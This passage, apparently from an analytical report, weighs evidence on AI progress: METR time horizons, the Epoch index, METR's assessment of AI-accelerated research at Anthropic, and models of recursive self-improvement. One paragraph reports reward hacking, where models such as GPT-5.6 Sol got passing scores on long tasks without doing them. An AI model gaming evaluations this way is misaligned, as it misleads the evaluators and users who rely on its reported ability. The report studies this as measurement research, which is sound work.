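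People who expected slower growth have also had to revise their forecasts. In January, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative, as she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). GPT-6 Astra has since reached about 40 hours. Another group measured how well models do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

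Returning to seven-month doublings would delay a working-year horizon only until 2030. A much later date would require a much sharper slowdown, which limits on computing power might cause. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year over that period, the horizon grew by roughly half an order of magnitude for each order of magnitude of effective compute. If that relationship holds, seven-month doublings continue until the end of 2030, and effective compute then grows by only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, a horizon of a hundred working years would arrive in about 2042. At 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, it would arrive in about 2064, and a horizon a hundred times longer still would arrive in about 2104. Such late dates are coherent, but they require both a severe slowdown and a very demanding target.

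The trend could also accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says many people expect this because the planning and error correction that let a system complete a project of several weeks should also let it complete one of several months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28. A reader of Todd's article objected that being able to handle tasks of several weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to direct a huge project for years.

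METR says that, for models up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowing. But it notes that the early part of a curve that levels off looks exponential, and that small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The measurements so far therefore can't be used to locate a ceiling.

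### If the tests are unlike the work

Most critics of the METR trend say it exaggerates what AI can do outside the tests. If performance on real work lags by a fixed factor, exponential growth soon makes up the difference, so the gap changes forecast dates less than one might expect. The table converts several such gaps into months of delay.

| Gap | Factor | Shift at 4-month doublings | Shift at 7-month doublings |
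|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% | About 6 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Top of the Mythos interval against the bottom | 6.5 | 11 months | 19 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success or as failure | At least 24 | 18 months | 32 months |
| Tests against real work at OpenAI, at 80% success | 33 | 20 months | 35 months |
| A field where horizons are a hundred times shorter | 100 | 27 months | 47 months |

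In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that METR's graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of today's AI. He adds that models have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% or 95% success. METR replies that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects higher levels to follow. It says that measuring 99% success would take many more tasks, and that a perfect system would fail the test if even 2% of them were faulty. This reasonably explains why METR has no 99% figure, but the trend at that level remains a guess.

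METR has few long tasks with which to measure AI performance. Its January release raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but a month later METR said in a progress report that the suite was already nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks. Lee quotes a warning from David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." This noise makes any one model's result a poor basis for claiming that progress has sped up, but it matters much less across a series of results that runs from seconds to days.

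Some AI systems cheat by getting a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. According to Metavert, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

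Marcus doubts that a model with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks could watch a new film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but horizons of very different lengths. The data for many of these fields were less robust. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's would be two to four years behind if its horizon doubles as quickly.

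The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, because this could affect the rate of growth in measured performance as well as its level. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR agrees that its contractors probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed automatic tests.

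The November update tested work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve equal improvements. METR tried it in July on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so people were better value at larger budgets.

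Company data can show whether AI performance on real work follows the same trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that this length grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than the METR trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%.

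METR's formula gives a rough idea of what OpenAI's figures mean. Drawing a logistic curve through the two results for each month gives these horizons:

| Real research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents got much better at long tasks that they complete only some of the time, but the length of task they complete reliably barely grew. If the length they complete 80% of the time kept doubling every 19 months, it would reach a working year around 2047, close to the expert panel's date for AGI. But that doubling time is very fragile. It would fall to about seven months if OpenAI's October figure were one percentage point higher for the shorter tasks and one point lower for the longer tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно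 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff may also have given agents different kinds of task as the models improved. Slow growth in reliability on real work is the best argument for distrusting the early dates, but seven months of data from one company can't establish that the growth is slow.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second trend comes from the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Todd. Because different models are tested on some of the same benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate how hard each benchmark is and compare models tested on different ones. It finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, faster than before. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the best score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. METR's November finding about Anthropic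 rests partly on Anthropic's version, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points means it doubles every 3.7 months. Both figures agree well with METR's recent rates, but they are only partly independent of METR's data because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

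The same model can look ordinary or extraordinary depending on the benchmarks used. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and *agentic* tasks, in which the AI acts on its own over many steps. He predicted from Anthropic's scores that the model would have an 80% horizon of around six hours, and called the result a key thing to watch, but METR measured 3.1 hours.

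An index like this can't by itself predict when superintelligence will arrive, because no score on it is defined as superintelligent. One outside estimate gave Mythos Preview about 161 points. At 14 points a year, the best score would pass 200 in early 2029 and 300 in 2036, but there is no basis in the index for choosing either as the threshold. A forecaster could instead use Naam's rule to find the score that matches an 80% time horizon of one working year. That score is about 208, which the trend would reach in 2029. But this threshold comes from METR's scale, so the forecast is subject to all the doubts about what that scale measures.

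### When AI solves a benchmark

Epoch AI added Tier 4, a group of research-level problems, to FrontierMath in July 2025. The best system at the time scored about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a top score of 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. In September, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra using the foundation's standard software. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day using software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

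Results like these refute forecasts that the problems would remain unsolved for many years. They also show that AI can do this kind of work, at least with the right supporting software. In mathematics, the skill seems to extend beyond the test. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in thezvi's *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He wrote that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

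The models that are good at solving new puzzles are still unreliable at everyday tasks. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks involving email, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that the model's successor solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

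A benchmark also stops measuring progress once AI systems have solved it. Two systems that both score 98% could differ enormously in ability, and neither score indicates how far its system is from superintelligence. A rise from 5% to 98% in fourteen months doesn't mean that AI made 93% of the progress needed for any harder goal, because the people who wrote the test chose how difficult it would be.

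## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what an AI system can do, but not whether it helps its developer build the next system sooner. The forecasts that put superintelligence soonest depend on that help. Until November 2026, outsiders had to rely mainly on what AI companies chose to report about it. METR then made an outside estimate from Anthropic's internal data, and it was higher than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected progress to become only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. The surprise led the AI Futures Project and others to bring their forecasts forward.

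### One worker, one company, one line on a graph

"Twice as fast" can describe one worker, a company's research as a whole, or the rate at which its models improve. *Uplift* is how many times faster work goes with AI help than without it. One worker's uplift is usually much larger than the resulting speedup in model improvement.

Suppose Priya, a researcher at an AI company, spends half her time writing code, and AI makes her coding ten times faster. A project that used to take her ten days now takes five and a half, so her uplift is about 1.8. Her company speeds up by less than she does, because her experiments still have to run on its chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

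(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

Research compute is the computing power used to run experiments rather than to train the finished model. If all Priya's colleagues get the same uplift and the company adds no chips, software progress speeds up by 1.8⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.4. The models also improve because the company trains them with more computing power each year, which Priya's faster coding doesn't affect. If software accounts for two-thirds of the improvement, a tenfold speed-up in coding makes the models get better about 1.3 times as fast.

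### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, and they interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithms, staffing and the amount of code its employees wrote. It withheld a few things as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

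The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure compares points gained per year, and a point on the index isn't a natural unit like an hour.

This result and the case for a lasting acceleration both depend heavily on a few unreleased models that the public cannot test. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 in its report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it added the newer models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was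 a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

METR published several ranges, which cover different kinds of uncertainty:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Noise in the scores |
| Anthropic's index, other analyses | 1.1–2.9 | Choice of method |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | Which models to include |
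| METR staff's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3–3) | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure of 1.4 is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was progressing, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is smaller. For example, if a company's models now gain 23 points a year and used to gain 12, its progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, but the factor is only 1.4 if they really used to gain 16.

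METR also says its estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that members of METR's team disagreed, but that the group still believed the pace had doubled.

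METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR doesn't think the other obvious candidates (a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough) can explain why the acceleration has lasted, though any of them might have started it.

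That reasoning has a weak point, because METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the line on the graph first became steeper. AI would have had to replace those causes as they faded, keeping the line steep throughout. This could easily happen at a company whose AI was improving all year, but it is harder to verify than a single cause.

METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, data and computing power for experiments, and saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. Its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, so METR isn't confident that it found them all. Employees described AI mostly as an assistant, with people still in charge of the research, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

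Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the roughly 100-page report METR gave it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider with the full report might still disagree with METR's 80% figure.

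### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI's help doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. This gives it a reason to say it hasn't reached the threshold. It also had a reason to appear to be making fast progress, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that November.

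In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

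Two more statements, both from Anthropic, followed within a week of METR's assessment. On 9 November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is partly a forecast.

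By METR's numbers, AI has come close to doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's help alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. METR's uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could be above or below 2.

Anthropic has also published measures of how much work its models do. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. It collaborated on about 90% of the work, and more than 30,000 agents were running at any one time. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the trend to near-complete automation by the end of 2027. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If 10,000 agents run experiments that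 nobody would otherwise have bothered with, AI's share rises a lot, but progress may rise only a little.

Anthropic's employees merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies an uplift of more than two for an individual researcher, provided the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. The uplift is far below eight because coding is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose research output is the product of code and all other work, each raised to a power equal to its former share of the work. If coding was a third of the work, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). If it was half, output rises 2.8-fold. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and AI may well write longer code than people do.

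The largest figures come from polls on the company's Slack, where employees clicked an emoji to show how much AI had sped them up. In October, users of the best internal model reported an average speedup of about 12 times, twice what employees had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were hard to answer carefully.

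People also seem to overestimate the value of working faster. In a separate survey on AI use, METR (2026) asked participants how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median estimate was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. AI makes some tasks so easy that people do more of them, and those tasks were often less important. Compared with working without AI, participants estimated that their work was 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

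### More computing power for experiments

Tadepalli first endorsed METR's conclusions but later changed his mind about the cause. He argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, using twice as much research compute as the earlier trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no extra help.

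Tadepalli thinks it would be "crazy" for a company to see its researchers become much more productive and not give them more chips. An Anthropic researcher interviewed by METR said that staff are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If AI makes researchers K times as productive and Anthropic also multiplies their computing power by K, software progress speeds up by K⁰·⁵⁵ × K⁰·⁴⁵, or K. This attributes 55% of the speedup to AI's labour and 45% to the extra chips. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

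Tadepalli recognises that chips may become more expensive as a company takes more of them, since it has to buy them or divert them from customers. Anthropic would then add fewer chips, and more of the credit would go to AI. He calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

His argument makes the 80% doubtful, but he infers the extra chips from what a sensible company would do rather than from data on Anthropic's purchases. METR saw enough data on experiments to judge whether computing power would become a bottleneck, and it still gave AI most of the credit.

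Research compute alone is also an unlikely explanation. Tadepalli had calculated that a sevenfold speed-up in labour would make Anthropic's overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. In the same model, Anthropic would need about eleven times its trend level of research compute to get that result from compute alone. A threefold labour speed-up combined with three times the trend level of compute would have almost the same effect and is much more plausible. His critique therefore does more to reduce the amount of AI help needed to explain the acceleration than to show that AI wasn't important.

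AI's share also depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI could reasonably get credit for the chips' contribution as well as its own. Anyone predicting the effect of a government cap on research compute needs to keep the two contributions separate, as Tadepalli does. Forecasters do too, because no company can keep tripling its research compute relative to trend.

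### What researchers would give up

Greenblatt has proposed a stricter way to think about uplift than asking people how much faster they feel. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he says that AI makes a company's labour four times as fast if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, without any AI. He considered this very unlikely for Mythos, although Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain.

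Tadepalli turns such claims into trade-offs. If AI really made labour seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental compute than give up frontier AI. The percentage for researchers is so high because his figures make sevenfold speed worth about 49-fold headcount. Extra people duplicate each other's work, while faster people do not. The same formulas give the other rows in this table:

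| Labour speed-up | Share of researchers worth giving up | Share of research compute worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 3 | 89% | 74% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount. Those answers imply a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift was a little higher.

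The gap between the two companies' figures, 1.3 and 12, is partly due to the different baselines in the questions. Anthropic's employees compared their work with having no AI, while OpenAI's researchers imagined going back to GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025. If GPT-5.2 already made OpenAI's researchers twice as fast as they would have been without AI, their total speedup would be 2 × 1.3, or 2.6. But for the total to reach seven, GPT-5.2 would have had to make them more than five times as fast, so Tadepalli's doubts about the sevenfold figure still hold.

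OpenAI's baseline is also more useful for explaining what METR measured. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when employees were already using AI. The earlier pace included the help they got from AI then, so only the help they have gained since can explain the change. If AI made Anthropic's staff twice as fast in October 2025 and makes them twelve times as fast now, the relevant increase is sixfold. OpenAI's baseline is about two months too late, but the comparison is otherwise right.

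OpenAI's answers still can't be assumed to match Anthropic's. The companies use different models, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically. The conversion also depends on how much an extra researcher adds. If research speed were proportional to headcount, giving up 40% of staff would imply a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 1.3. But if Anthropic's researchers resemble OpenAI's, AI labour can account for only a small part of a doubling, and the rest must come from either computing power or the way the doubling was measured. Asking Anthropic's staff the same question, with a model from October 2025 as the baseline, would help to settle this.

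### Signs outside Anthropic

Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's recovery is evidence that AI's help has not become decisive, because if it had, the companies with the best internal models should be increasing their lead. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped thinking of DeepMind as a leading developer, but its recent models Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon did very well on benchmarks. He finds that DeepMind's research-automation results look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

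DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence than the OpenAI survey. Google could have caught up by making better use of its enormous computing resources and by learning from what the leaders had already shown to work. The gap between the companies' unreleased models may also be wider than the gap between their public ones, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The recovery does show that any advantage Anthropic and OpenAI got from their internal models by late 2026 was too small to keep a well-funded rival's public models far behind.

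Counting discoveries avoids relying on company data. In August, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate, according to METR's list of notes. Algorithms are the most relevant to AI research, but companies may keep the best ones secret. A rise in mathematical or security discoveries would show that AI is useful to people in those fields, but not that AI companies are building better models faster. Even if the rate of public discoveries had not risen, research could still have sped up at Anthropic, whose newest models had not been released.

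### From a faster pace to a date

Fairly strong evidence indicates that Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks, and AI's help is very probably part of the reason. A doubling of the rate of improvement is a reasonable central estimate, but the increase could be much smaller. How much AI contributed is much less certain, because the best public evidence is staff opinions, an argument by elimination and a judgement whose grounds are mostly secret.

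Even a perfect measurement of the pace would not give a date for superintelligence, because the date also depends on how much progress is still needed. The next table shows the wait for three people who disagree about that, using METR's central estimate and the ends of its staff's range:

| Years needed at the old pace | Wait if 1.3 times as fast | Wait if 2 times as fast | Wait if 3 times as fast |
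|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 15 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 100 | 77 years | 50 years | 33 years |

Someone who thought superintelligence was a century away at the old pace can fully accept METR's estimate and still expect to wait fifty years. Applying the speed-up to every kind of progress, as the table does, is also a generous assumption. METR measured well-specified tasks, and faster AI research may not bring equally fast progress in other fields.

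All these waits depend on the new pace staying constant. It could rise if better AI keeps making research faster, or fall if companies choose to slow down or run short of chips. On 30 November Amodei wrote that AI might soon be able to create its own next generation but can't yet, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In the same essay he said Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next large model by at least six weeks. If superintelligence was twenty years away at the old pace, it can arrive before 2030 only if progress speeds up well beyond METR's estimate, and one year of faster growth at one company is too little to show whether it will.

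## Models of AI research that accelerates itself

Those who predict the earliest dates for superintelligence assume that AI progress will keep getting faster, because better AI will do more of the research that produces the next AI. Economists and forecasters have modeled this feedback loop, and in their models progress can speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending mostly on one number that nobody has measured well.

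### When the loop runs away

An AI company with a fixed number of chips can still improve its *software efficiency*, for example by finding a training method that reaches the same ability with half the computation. If AI does all the company's research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research per day. The next improvement should then come sooner, unless it takes at least twice as much research to find.

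The *returns to software research*, written r, compare these two effects. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so that

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research)^r

For efficiency to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 1.2, that factor is 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 0.89 times as long (1.78 ÷ 2). If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

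| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month | Time for all further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years | No limit |

When r is above 1, the times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Taken literally, the model implies infinite efficiency after 9.2 months at r = 1.2. No real software can be infinitely efficient, so r has to fall below 1 eventually. An r above 1 today would mean growth is about to accelerate, but we couldn't use it to predict how far the acceleration will go.

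*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that keeps speeding up without more people or chips, and points out that fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee one. If r is 0.7, progress could jump when AI takes over the research and then slow down from that higher pace. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

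### Estimates of r

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled every year, which makes r exactly 1, the border between progress speeding up and slowing down. Their figure for research effort is rough. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

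They also list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, by Hans Gundlach, Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill and their co-authors. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, while others cover the whole process. Dividing each by the same threefold growth in research effort gives very different values of r:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Implied r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
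|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| Gundlach, pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Ho in 2024, pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1 |
| Whitfill, whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| Ho in 2026, whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.70 |

The published evidence is therefore consistent with both an explosion and a rapid slowdown. Research effort is also uncertain, because companies don't publish how much computing power their AI researchers use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, while efficiency still triples each year, r is only about 0.5. Calculating r as a ratio of growth rates also assumes steady growth, which an acceleration would end.

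In 2025, Forethought published a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion, and another by Davidson and Tom Houlden on how fast and how large one would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite the first report and a 2024 study by Erdil and others for the finding that software progress has not been self-sustaining with a fixed number of human researchers, because earlier discoveries don't make later ones easy enough. An explosion would therefore need AI to supply the extra research.

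Past values of r may also be a poor guide to future ones, since some parts of the work have limited room for improvement. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. AI may also improve only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, and further work on that part gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that looks self-sustaining until the other part makes up nearly all the cost.

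Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, described a similar limit in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). O'Neill thinks the outcome depends on how far today's methods are from the best learner that a chip could run. If they are already fairly close, the doublings will run out soon, even if r starts well above 1. By contrast, the usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI even slightly better than every human researcher could run in hundreds of thousands of copies, which would outweigh any bottleneck.

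### Whether experiments need more chips

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply may spend most of their time waiting for results. In Greenblatt's formula, where research labour has an exponent of 0.55, doubling the AI's labour without adding chips for experiments speeds up research only 1.46-fold. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.78 ÷ 1.46, or 1.22, times as long as the last, so progress slows. Under this formula, r has to exceed 1.8 for an explosion.

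But more efficient software may also reduce the number of chips each experiment needs. If a test that used to need a thousand chips now needs five hundred, the company can run twice as many tests without buying more chips, and the threshold for r falls back to 1. This works if researchers can keep learning from tests on models with the same level of ability. If they always have to test ideas on models as large as the newest ones, better software improves their experiments but doesn't let them run more.

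Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter by looking at how companies responded when the price of computing power changed relative to wages. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and say it's unclear whether the need for experimental computing power grows along with training runs. Companies seem to value experiments highly. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other training that never directly produced a public product, and only 10% went to final training runs. Moving all the chips from final runs to experiments would therefore have added only about 11% to the computing power OpenAI used for experiments and other training.

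Gundlach's results suggest another bottleneck. Algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, so some discoveries may help only when a company has more chips for training. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which AI ability stops rising once the supply of chips stops growing, however much algorithms improve. They also give the good counterargument that researchers may have found improvements for large models because companies kept building large models. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, as university laboratories already do.

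A third limit is how much work can happen at once. If an experiment's design depends on the previous result, more copies of the AI can't start it any sooner. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, whose July 2026 report is cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that this limit could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has taken over all the research.

Companies could resolve much of this dispute. They could randomly vary how much labour and computing power research teams get and compare the results, or save money by running the experiment with AI agents instead of people. The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

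### Is the loop strong enough today?

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so doubling software efficiency less than doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points. With r equal to 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the company's research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

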